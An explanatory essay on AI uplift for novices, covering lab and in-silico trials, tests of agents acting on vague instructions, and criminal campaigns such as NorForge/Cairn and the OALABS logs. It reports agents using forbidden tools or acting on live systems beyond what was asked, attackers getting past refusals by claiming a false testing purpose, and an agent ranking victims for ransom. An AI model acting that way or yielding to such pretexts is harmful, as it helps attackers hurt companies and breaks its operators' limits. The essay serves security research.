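In biology, a novice has to do much of the work by hand, so a study can test advice without an agent taking over. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the strongest AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

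The five tasks together stand in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers chose a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Scientists judged the results without knowing which arm each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet arm. Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change such a result. Two more successes would have put the AI arm ahead, at 7.8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect of AI access could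 be anything from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

Other measures favoured the AI arm. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69 per cent of the AI arm succeeded against 55 per cent of the internet arm, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner. The AI arm also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the AI arm was an estimated 1.4 times as likely as the internet arm to succeed on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues designed that analysis after seeing how few people finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance. Their data suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely.

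One source of trouble was the models' advice, which was often wrong on one of the core tasks. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet arm but got them right no more often. About 40 per cent of the AI arm never uploaded a photograph of their work, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. Both arms rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think less of the models' help, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

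Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). A ratio this large is possible even if both groups scored low. If the internet group had answered 5 per cent of the questions correctly, for example, the AI group would have answered about 21 per cent correctly.

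On three of the four question sets with results from experts, novices with AI also beat experts without it. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices could take far longer. Ten of the novices, who had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, did many of the written tasks and alternated in a fixed order between working with and without AI. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work either with or without AI.

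The models working alone often did better than novices using them, even though the set-up favored the novices in several ways. Some novices had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they were probably better at using AI than most people. On one long task, they received a key scientific paper that the models did not. The researchers also scored a model's refusal as zero. The many novices who did worse than the model alone may have asked poor questions or replaced right answers with wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants were not getting the best out of the models.

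The two biology studies fit the idea that difficulty carrying out the work holds novices back more than lack of knowledge does. With models from about the same time, novices made a fourfold gain in answering questions but only a small, uncertain gain in laboratory work. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and tasks, and because bad advice caused some of the laboratory failures, which practical skill would not have prevented. Neither study tested what happens when an AI agent does the laboratory work itself.

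In a post for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the laboratory trial's organisers writes that a trial measures the model's ability and the participants' skill at using it together, so slow learners can make a model look weaker than it would be in the hands of a persistent attacker. The organiser adds that the trial covered only one threat model, a novice working in a laboratory. Trials of expert teams working on new designs would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and new research has no agreed test of success. The organiser also recommends that AI companies build safeguards before trial results show a need for them, because safeguards take months to develop.

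### Novices who ran an agent themselves

As of early October 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have given novices their own agent. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), a small case study, comes closest. It examined how an agent system built for security work helps novices get started with CTF challenges. The agent gave them an overview and a structure, which reduced the mental effort of the early stages, but it also raised problems of trust and dependence. The study combined performance measures with structured reflection on the learning process. Because it was not a trial, it can't show how much the agent added.

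In Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition, experienced teams gained from agents and less skilled teams did worse. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the three-day competition had 36 challenges, and across all skill levels, teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without them. Among elite teams, the figure rose to 4.1 times.

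This points in the opposite direction from RAND's trial, in which novices appeared to gain more than technical people. The interface could explain the difference, because beginners may gain most from advice, and agents may be most useful to people who can direct them. But the gap between the two groups in RAND's trial could be due to chance, and the teams in the competition chose whether to use agents. Among the weak teams, those that handed the work to an agent may have been weaker to begin with than those that relied on their own members.

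### A trial with five arms

A conclusive trial would use the same tasks in all five arms and the same model in the four that have AI. Novices would work with only the internet in the first arm, use the model as a chatbot in the second, and run it as an agent in the third. Security experts would run the same agent in the fourth, and the agent would work alone in the fifth.

Researchers need to specify in advance which difference they want to estimate (the estimand). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues against using "uplift" as a primary term, partly because the word does not specify an estimand. A study with five arms has several possible estimands, each relevant to a different question.

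Comparing one group of novices with internet access, a second with a chatbot and a third with an agent separates knowledge uplift from what the agent's execution adds. RAND's trial had no agent group. The three-way comparison requires a chatbot that only gives advice, so researchers would have to switch off the code execution and web browsing that many commercial chatbots now offer. Safeguards also need the same settings in the chatbot and agent groups, or a difference in refusals would look like a difference in execution.

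The difference in performance between novices with an agent and the agent alone shows what the novices contribute. It may well be negative, as it often was for Zhang and colleagues' novices with chatbots. The agent working alone must receive the novices' task sheet word for word, and nobody may intervene, even if a process hangs, so that the researchers' own expertise doesn't affect the result.

The difference between experts' and novices' results with an agent measures how much the operator's understanding still matters when the agent does the work. No existing study has measured this. The experts would have to work only through instructions to the agent, because an expert who took over a difficult step would add their own technical work to the result, as happened when the expert in the live competition fetched a file for the agent. A further arm of experts without AI would show whether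 the agent gives experts anything beyond speed.

Researchers can randomly assign novices to the internet, chatbot or agent arm, but they can't randomly assign expertise. Experts may also be older, more patient or more interested in security puzzles than the novices, so the comparison between experts and novices is weaker than the other comparisons between people. The researchers would have to record such differences and adjust for them.

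Such studies would also need a strict definition of a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of how much a model helps non-experts plan attacks with unconventional weapons, sets both a minimum and a maximum level of education for most fields. The minimum matters because a trial measures very little if its participants cannot follow the task instructions.

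Gupta and colleagues used three groups. One planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second, one planned only without the model, and one had the model from the start. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Using the same people twice also removes much of the variation between individuals, so a study needs fewer participants. But the people who revised had a second day to think, and no group revised without the model, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra time. In a trial of agents, the same people should not move from the agent arm to the chatbot arm, since they may have learned the solution by watching the agent.

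### How many people it would take

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ at the conventional threshold of 0.05, a trial needs roughly this many participants in each arm:

n ≈ 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The rates below are invented, but the 18-point gap in the chatbot comparison matches RAND's result for novices on the easiest chain.

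| Comparison | What it isolates | Success rates | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with chatbot, novice with internet | Advice | 40% and 22% | 100 |
| Novice with agent, novice with chatbot | The agent doing the steps | 80% and 40% | 20 |
| Expert with agent, novice with agent | The operator's expertise | 90% and 80% | 200 |
| Novice with agent, agent alone | The novice's contribution | 80% and 85% | 900 |

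If agents help novices as much as RAND's re-test suggests, 20 people per arm would be enough to detect the effect of execution. Comparisons that test whether understanding matters involve smaller gaps and need many more people. Running the agent alone costs little, so researchers could repeat it thousands of times and nearly eliminate the random error in that arm, but they would still need about 500 novices to detect a gap of 5 points. Under the stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims, these sample sizes rise by about 70 per cent.

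A realistic version might give up on detecting the smallest gap and recruit 200 novices with an agent, 200 experts with an agent and 100 novices in each of the other two arms. Those 600 people would be almost four times as many as in either RAND's trial or the laboratory trial, and the 200 experts would be the hardest to find. Money may be less of an obstacle. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but according to METR's post, most of that was fixed and giving participants another model would have added little. Staff time was scarcer, since setting up the trial took the full attention of four people for over a year.

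Giving each participant several challenges and scoring how far they get would yield more data from fewer people. On challenges that Claude Code solves every time, the novice, the expert and the agent alone would all score close to 100 per cent, which would hide any difference between them. On very hard ones everyone would fail, as most people did on RAND's harder chains. The trial needs tasks that the agent alone completes perhaps half of the time, with defenders who can notice an intruder, so that better direction can change the result.

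### Models that age during the trial

About nine months passed between the first session of RAND's trial and its publication. At the pace Lyptus Research estimated, the length of task that models could handle would have tripled in that time. Four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial, though it ran for only eight weeks. Active Site gave the AI arm access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so its result reflects a mixture of models. Fixing the model at the start gives a clear result for one model, but that model may be out of date by the time the result is published.

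One remedy is to rerun the agent-alone arm more often than the arm with novices. The agent-alone arm has no participants, so researchers can repeat it within days of each new release. If novices with an agent scored 80 per cent when the agent alone scored 85, the researchers could use that gap to estimate how novices would do with the next model. The estimate would be wrong if the gap changed, for instance because newer models prompted operators with better questions or handled vague requests better. Researchers would need another trial with people to detect such a change.

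METR's post proposes that researchers run large trials about twice a year to check the automated tests that developers run on every model between trials. It also suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants keep joining as new models come out. Some participants would have to keep using an older model so that researchers could tell whether better results came from a better model or a better group of recruits. The post accepts that a company will sometimes release a model before the next trial is finished, provided it can tighten the safeguards afterwards. Companies can't do this with open models, which people can copy and run on their own computers.

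## How agents act on vague instructions

In most tests so far, researchers wrote the tasks and knew exactly what they wanted done. Novices leave gaps in their requests, partly because they can't mention details they don't know exist. An agent can make up for an operator's lack of understanding only if it can handle those gaps.

### What an instruction can leave out

Suppose the shop owner who moved her website now asks an agent to email her customers about a sale. Her request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the agent needs in order to do what she has in mind. It has four gaps:

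- the target, or whom the agent should write to (everyone who ever bought something, or only the people on her newsletter list)
- the method (which mailing service to use, and whether to send one message or several)
- the limits (in many countries the law forbids marketing emails to people who have unsubscribed)
- the test of success (whether the job ends when the messages go out, when they arrive or when orders come in)

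A detail can also be ambiguous instead of missing. "Last month's customers" could mean the people who ordered last month or the people who received their goods then.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of their questions, using two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the web and writes a report with citations. In 176 cases, the person's final question contained information that the first version lacked. This included scope, such as a period or place, in 45 per cent of these cases, precise terminology in 37 per cent, and preferences about the answer in 33 per cent, with some cases in more than one category. Three people are a very small sample, but one would expect novices to lack precise terminology. Someone who doesn't know the name of a class of drugs will write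 "pain relievers", even if they word the rest carefully.

### What an agent can do about a gap

The agent can guess from context. If the shop has a single mailing list, the owner probably means that one. The agent can also look up the answer, for example by checking the mailing service's records to see who has unsubscribed, but only if someone has recorded it somewhere the agent has access to.

An agent can fill some gaps in its instructions by trial and error. It could send a draft to the owner's own address, notice that a picture doesn't load, and fix it. This works for steps it can undo, but it can't recall an email from 3,000 inboxes. It could also ask her which customers she means, which helps only if she knows. Or it can stop and report the problem, which is the right choice if it finds two customer lists, can't tell which one she wants, and gets no reply.

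When an instruction is vague, the user learns that something was missing if the agent asks a question or stops, but she may never find out if it guesses, looks things up or experiments. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, ranks the ability to draw out missing details in conversation above the ability to notice that a request like "book a flight" is incomplete.

### How often agents ask, guess or fail

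In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle routine work on software systems, such as deleting old copies of code or silencing an alert. For each of 69 tasks, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction and kept everything else the same. The agents ran without asking for approval before each action. They tested five combinations of model and scaffolding, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4.

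The agents acted in 48 to 83 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. They changed the wrong thing or more than they needed to in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs, which is 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which they acted.

Agents' success rate fell most when the instruction was vague about the target. When it named one specific object, agents did exactly the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", the figure was 8.6 per cent. Vague wording about the action lowered success less, from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. Agents were almost as likely to act on a shared or live system (64.0 per cent of runs) as on a contained one (65.5 per cent), although a mistake on a shared or live system would do far more harm.

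Agents asked the user a question in 1.7 to 44.5 per cent of runs, depending heavily on both the model and the scaffolding. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program and in 10.5 per cent inside OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. When the instruction was vaguest about the action, they asked less often than when it was slightly clearer, perhaps because they had no concrete options to offer.

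The models in that test were mostly small. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks such as transcribing audio or writing a report from access logs. They removed or blurred the goal, the context (mainly the inputs and sources to use) or the constraints in the instructions, and ran the agents 20,160 times. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and followed the rules in the full instruction.

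With complete instructions, 76.5 per cent of runs succeeded. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when the instructions left out the goal, and to 19.4 per cent when they left out the context. When they left out the constraints, no run succeeded, but the agents still finished the task 77.5 per cent of the time. The agents had access to forbidden tools and data, and they almost always used them when the instructions didn't rule them out. The success rate was zero partly because the test held agents to rules they had never seen.

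The shop owner would be appalled if the agent emailed people who had unsubscribed, but an attacker cares little about most limits that protect other people. A novice attacker who forgets to state them loses almost nothing, since the agent finishes about as often without them. Staying unnoticed is one limit that would matter to an attacker, and a novice may not think to mention it. Neither study tested this case.

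The agents that Huang and colleagues tested seldom asked for help when instructions were incomplete. They asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of these runs with three of the four kinds of scaffolding, and in 26.6 per cent with the fourth. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by substituting the same agent's results on the same task with complete instructions. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, and from 19.4 to 29.1 per cent when context was missing. It would reach only 3.2 per cent when constraints were missing, because agents rarely ask about rules when nothing suggests that rules exist.

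Those estimates assume that the user can answer fully. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in software engineering, treats whether users can answer as a separate research question. If an agent asks the shop owner which mailing protocol she prefers, she will probably tell it to decide, which leaves her instruction as vague as before. Asking which customers she means would have clarified it.

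Agents tend to ask for clarification less often than is useful, but training can change this. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask when it is worthwhile, produced one that asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it was right about whether to ask in 84 per cent of cases.

Wen and colleagues removed scope, terminology and preferences from research questions and gave both the original and vague versions to three deep research agents. The reports on the vague versions met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often. Even when agents recognised that something was missing, they often carried on without asking and filled the gap with assumptions from their training. Checking a report's citations would therefore not reveal that it answers a different question.

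### When detail makes little difference

*From Simple to Impossible* (Lovin and Wallsten, 2025), published by the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Lovin and Wallsten asked six models to download data on fibre broadband in Iowa from a government website, using one prompt that said which button to click and a vaguer one that did not. Average success was 52 per cent with the exact prompt and 46 per cent with the vague one. After adjusting for differences between models, the estimated effect was 8.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

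With 150 runs per prompt, a simple calculation from the two averages gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −5 to +17 points for the benefit of detail, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Without the extra detail, OpenAI's model fell from 80 to 44 per cent, while Claude 4 rose from 76 to 84 per cent.

The more important limitation is that even the vague prompt named the website, the state and the type of data. It left out only the method. Put next to the other tests, the result is much less surprising:

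| What the instruction left out | Success with it | Success without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result the user wants | 76.5% | 12.5% | Huang and colleagues |
| The inputs or sources to use | 76.5% | 19.4% | Huang and colleagues |
| The limits | 76.5% | 0% (77.5% finished the task) | Huang and colleagues |
| A name that fits only one target | 67.9% | 8.6% | Ji and colleagues (runs in which the agent acted) |
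| The method | 52% | 46% | Lovin and Wallsten |

The tasks and models differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The pattern makes sense because models learn from their training data how people usually do things, but they have no access to the user's choice of target unless someone has written it down. This supports the claim that an operator's understanding matters less, because novices usually know what they want and mainly lack the method.

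Lovin and Wallsten argue that task complexity matters far more than prompt detail, since no agent managed the harder tasks of downloading several years of data or analysing it. Part of that failure may come from the wording. When the prompt asked for "all the fiber data", most agents fetched only the latest release. When another prompt named December 2022 and December 2024, they fetched older releases more often, although none completed the analysis. Lovin and Wallsten suggest that the only reliable way to get the earlier years may be to list every release, but the person writing the prompt would then have to know which releases exist.

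### Hacking tests with and without a target

Attackers do not always begin with a target. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* covers this case. The two security companies built ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents and used them to test agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the usual capture-the-flag (CTF) format.

Given one site at a time, the agents solved nine of the ten. Six cost less than $1 in model fees per success. The other three cost between $1 and $10, and the agents succeeded on them in only 30 to 60 per cent of runs. Wiz Research and Irregular still count these three as solved because retries are cheap. At a 30 per cent success rate, five independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

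The companies then asked the agents to find weaknesses anywhere on the domain that hosted all the challenges. The agents found fewer of the hidden strings, and each string they found cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites, made superficial checks and often dropped promising leads, while the human tester concentrated on whatever looked interesting.

Even this version of the test favoured the agents. Every site had a flaw, and the agents could confirm success by finding a hidden string. Without such proof, agents tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings. The agents also ran on Irregular's own software, which its developers had optimised for CTF challenges, so the results partly reflect expert help. However, the models date from 2025, and Wiz Research and Irregular expected later ones to search better.

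Extra information can also mislead an agent. In a real investigation, Wiz asked an agent to find out how an intruder had got in and gave it three leads from an initial scan. The agent spent about an hour and 500 actions on those leads and found nothing. A human investigator then started again with a broader search and found the cause in about five minutes. The human had the advantage of having watched the agent fail, but the case suggests that a novice who passes on a wrong hunch may do worse than one who offers none.

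### The NorForge campaign

In October 2026 the Norwegian-named researcher behind the clearest real case to date published his findings.

Snorre Fagerland (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, an article for the security company NorForge, reports finding more than 20 control panels that criminals had left open on the internet. The panels were for Cairn, an open-source platform that takes a starting point and a goal and coordinates AI agents until they reach the goal. One Chinese-speaking operator had 14 of the panels, with more than 1,100 attack projects in total.

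NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a syndicated Reuters report, describes how the operator directed AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, starting on 25 September. The instructions took fewer than 100 Chinese characters, perhaps 60 words in English. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had entered more than 100, or about 8 per cent. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland put the total model fees at roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in and $4 per site tried.

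The cost is the least reliable of these numbers. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a Vietnamese news report, NorForge had no usage data to calculate it from, and the estimate covers only the AI. The number of break-ins comes from the operator's own panels. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, but Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, if any. SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information.

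The operator can have supervised little of the work. At 23 hours each, the 100 successful attacks took about 2,300 hours in three weeks, so on average four or five of them were running at any moment. More than a thousand other attacks failed. Fagerland told Reuters he had previously assumed that such agents would need at least some supervision.

The agents in this campaign had targets, so their success doesn't contradict the Wiz and Irregular tests, in which agents did worse without one. The typical task that Fagerland reproduces refers to shops that the operator's software had already sorted by country and traffic and checked to make sure they could take orders. The agents had to work out the details of the method, which fits the pattern in the table. The campaign is strong evidence that agents can attack real sites for a day or more without help, but only weak evidence that they can choose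 victims when asked simply to make money.

The operator could also tolerate a failure rate of about 92 per cent, because a failed attempt cost a few dollars. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. That success rate is much higher, but 19 is a minimum, so there may have been other failures that nobody counted.

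### Short instructions from skilled people

Nothing published so far settles how much the NorForge operator knew. The operator's short instructions do not prove that a novice wrote them, since they outlined preferred tactics, which someone without any training could not have done. The operator also ran 14 panels and had software that prepared the tasks. Leaving the panels open to anyone, with login details visible on some of them, was careless, but skilled people also make such mistakes.

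Another case shows that an attacker who delegates to an agent isn't necessarily inexperienced. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent chose targets and started attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed damage came from attacks he carried out by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that he called himself a binary security researcher, someone who studies compiled programs for flaws.

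The main question is whether the campaign would have worked without the tactics. Researchers could test this on practice sites by giving agents the same task with and without the operator's outline. If the success rate hardly changed, a novice could have run the same campaign. RAND's results with simple prompts suggest this, though only for CTF challenges. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three groups have abused Cairn, so comparing their instructions and results might also help.

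### Filling gaps as a service and as a risk

If developers trained agents to refuse or fail whenever the user left out the method, agents would be much less useful to people without technical training. The shop owner, for example, doesn't know how mailing services record who has unsubscribed, and she shouldn't have to. Developers also can't make agents able to work out methods only for good causes, because working out how to move a website takes similar skills to working out how to break into one.

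Clarifying questions don't automatically make agents safer, because a good question helps an attacker just as it helps the shop owner. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to the agents' questions would almost triple success when the goal was missing. A novice can also learn from a question what there is to decide, much as some of RAND's participants got started with a chatbot's first answers.

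A question about authority is different because it helps the agent decide whether to do the task at all. Ji and colleagues base their test on an access-control model from NIST, the US standards agency, in which the decision to allow an action depends on who is asking, what they want to do, what they want to do it to, and the environment. They varied the last three but always assumed the user had permission, which is the missing detail that matters most in an attack.

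An agent could therefore ask anyone who wants it to probe a website whether they have permission, but attackers can lie. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) describes how state-sponsored hackers got past Anthropic's safeguards partly by presenting their attack as routine security testing.

Before testing a site's security, an agent could require proof that the user controls the site, which would be harder to fake than an answer. Search engines already do this before giving website owners private data about their sites, for example by asking them to place a small file on the site. The check would take an honest owner a few minutes and would stop an attacker without access. Professional testers would need their clients' cooperation, which they normally have. The check would also have made the NorForge campaign much harder to run,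 since the operator would have had to pass it more than 1,200 times, while the shop owner would pass it once.

The check works only if the operator can't remove it. Ji and colleagues found that the scaffolding affects whether an agent asks at all, and an operator who runs an open-source platform chooses the scaffolding. A company that hosts both the model and the agent can enforce a check, but one that only supplies the model to someone else's platform has to detect the attack from the requests it receives. The NorForge operator appears to have used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, so a check in one company's product might only have led the operator to shift more work to the other.

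## What a novice must still supply

The agents in the NorForge campaign attacked each shop for about a day without help, but someone had to choose online shops as victims, get the agents running and find a use for whatever they took. An attacker must supply more than the shop owner did when she moved her website, because the agent may refuse the job, the police may look for the person behind it, and access to a stranger's network earns nothing until somebody uses or sells it.

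### What stays with the operator

The table lists what remains for the operator when an agent carries out the attack, and whether each item takes knowledge of computer security.

| The operator supplies | Does it take knowledge of security? |
|---|---|
| Intent | No |
| A choice of target | Not if any victim will do |
| Access to a capable agent | Not to pay for it, some to steal it |
| Money and accounts | No |
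| A goal the agent will accept | Little |
| Persistence | No |
| Judgement when an attempt fails | Yes, unless there are plenty of other targets |
| Staying unidentified | Yes |
| Turning access into gain | Mostly knowledge of crime, not of computers |

Intent takes no training, and it may now distinguish attackers better than skill does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that state-backed groups and small criminal ones now differ mainly in what they want, since both can get the same capabilities. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they may make weak attackers look stronger than most are.

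Choosing a target is easy for someone who will take any victim. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker, possibly a small group, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker looked for any device with an exposed login page and a weak password. Someone who wants to attack a particular hospital or bank has to judge whether the agent can get past its defences.

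An operator can pay for an agent, run an open model or use somebody else's account. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals stealing the keys that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. A thief can sell the keys or use them to get computing power at the customer's expense, and the activity looks like the customer's. One French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. Buying stolen access takes less skill than stealing it, but novices are easy to cheat. One group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but gave its customers a different model and stole their login details.

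Getting an agent to accept the goal seems to depend more on experience with AI than on knowledge of security. In the William & Mary competition, participants with less AI experience received nearly all the refusals. Persistence takes no knowledge, and an agent makes it less tiring because the operator only has to start the next attempt.

Judgement is harder to do without. The AWS attacker's AI-written plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a target differed from the plan and could not work out why an attempt had failed. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one, which can make up for a lack of judgement as long as there are easier targets.

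To stay unidentified, an attacker must know what traces an attack leaves and have the discipline to act on that knowledge. The AWS attacker left plans, login details and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server.

Profiting from access to a network takes different skills from breaking in. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied early uses of AI on cybercrime forums and chat channels. They name administration, cashing out and dealing with customers as dull work that criminals have to automate before many schemes can grow. A novice at for-profit attacks may therefore be a fraudster who knows this work well but can't break into a network, or a skilled intruder who knows nothing about it. An agent that can break into networks helps the fraudster more.

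Some attackers do not need to make money from an attack. The activist who used stolen keys wanted to publish stolen records, so he needed no buyer for them. He put them on a website he built, where anyone could look up people connected with the political movement he opposed.

### The OALABS case

In June 2026, security researchers at OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which shows the operator's side of the work in unusual detail. An attacker had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and used it to attack other people. Before cleaning up, the friend copied the attacker's working directory. Because the agents had been running on the server, the copy included the attacker's instructions, the agents' reasoning, the tools they used and every refusal. It held more than 1,000 sessions, along with records of break-ins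 at 14 or more companies.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who supplied the intent and pointed the agent at targets. His instructions were often vague. The agent looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, checked that it had access and collected the data. Claude Code did almost all of this, and Codex played a minor role.

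He paid for little of it. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer who used it for website design. OALABS worked out from the session logs that the attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole installation two weeks later. His files contained other stolen installations, so he apparently did this routinely.

He had little trouble getting the agents to accept his goals. Claude blocked nine requests and Codex one, together under 1 per cent of the sessions, and he got past most of the blocks by giving a false purpose for the work. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation old by then, and newer ones may refuse more often. One of the OALABS researchers thinks a less restricted model, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could probably have done the same work.

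He was persistent. A thousand sessions for 14 known victims is about 70 sessions per victim. Some of those sessions had nothing to do with attacks and others must have gone into targets he failed to breach, so the average is a poor measure of the work behind any one break-in. The total does show that vague instructions can go with a lot of effort, since he did far more than type one sentence and wait for the result.

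He left most of the technical judgement to the agent. It is hard to say how well that worked, because calculating a success rate from his 14 successes would require the number of companies he tried.

He hid his identity poorly. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Ethiopia. His mistakes came partly from inexperience and partly from carelessness, which training doesn't always cure. But someone who understood that the agent kept a full record of every session on a server he didn't own would have been less likely to show it his CV.

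For each successful break-in, Claude drafted a report estimating what the stolen data was worth, and in one session it ranked several victims by how much ransom they might pay. The agents refused most often at this stage, because selling stolen data does not look like security testing. The attacker still got a list of suggestions for making money, including extortion, selling the data or the access, and stealing money directly. The logs contain no confirmation that he earned anything, but he could have made a sale without telling the agent.

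The case supports the claim that an agent can supply the technical part of an attack to someone who lacks it. The attacker's worst known results were in concealment and profit, where the agent gave advice at most. The 14 companies were still harmed, because he had taken their data whether or not he sold it. His poor results matter more for predicting how many people will follow him, since attackers who earn nothing and get caught are likely to stop and to deter others.

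"Novice" may also overstate his inexperience. He ran agents remotely on other people's servers and moved whole installations between machines, which many computer users could not do. An agent may have done some of this for him too, since OALABS found that Claude had a part in breaking into the developer's server.

### Attackers' logs across skill levels

An attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI, according to an August 2026 study by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. Talos studied logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed on computers running Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and the coding tool Cursor. The logs came from people at many skill levels, so Talos could compare attackers, which a single case does not allow.

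| Talos's view of the operator | What the operator brought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little understanding of programming | A clear aim and, apparently, control of nearly 2,000 television devices | Basic software for flooding websites with traffic, which the agent then resisted improving |
| Novice-to-intermediate developer, skilled at mass email | Design ideas and knowledge of how email delivery behaves | A large but unreliable mailing platform |
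| Novice-to-intermediate developer, intermediate at running attacks | A list of 9,180 targets and detailed standing instructions | Data from 54 of them |
| Junior-to-intermediate security tester, weaker developer | Familiarity with common testing tools | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack, none correct |
| Skilled team | A framework that split attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents | A series of break-ins with nobody directing the steps |

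The operator who wanted to flood websites got working software from an agent without understanding how it worked. Each time it broke, he had to go back to the agent, which by then had begun to suspect what the software was for. A programmer could have repaired it alone. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), which covered the study first, similarly reports that novices in general struggled to get beyond building attack tools.

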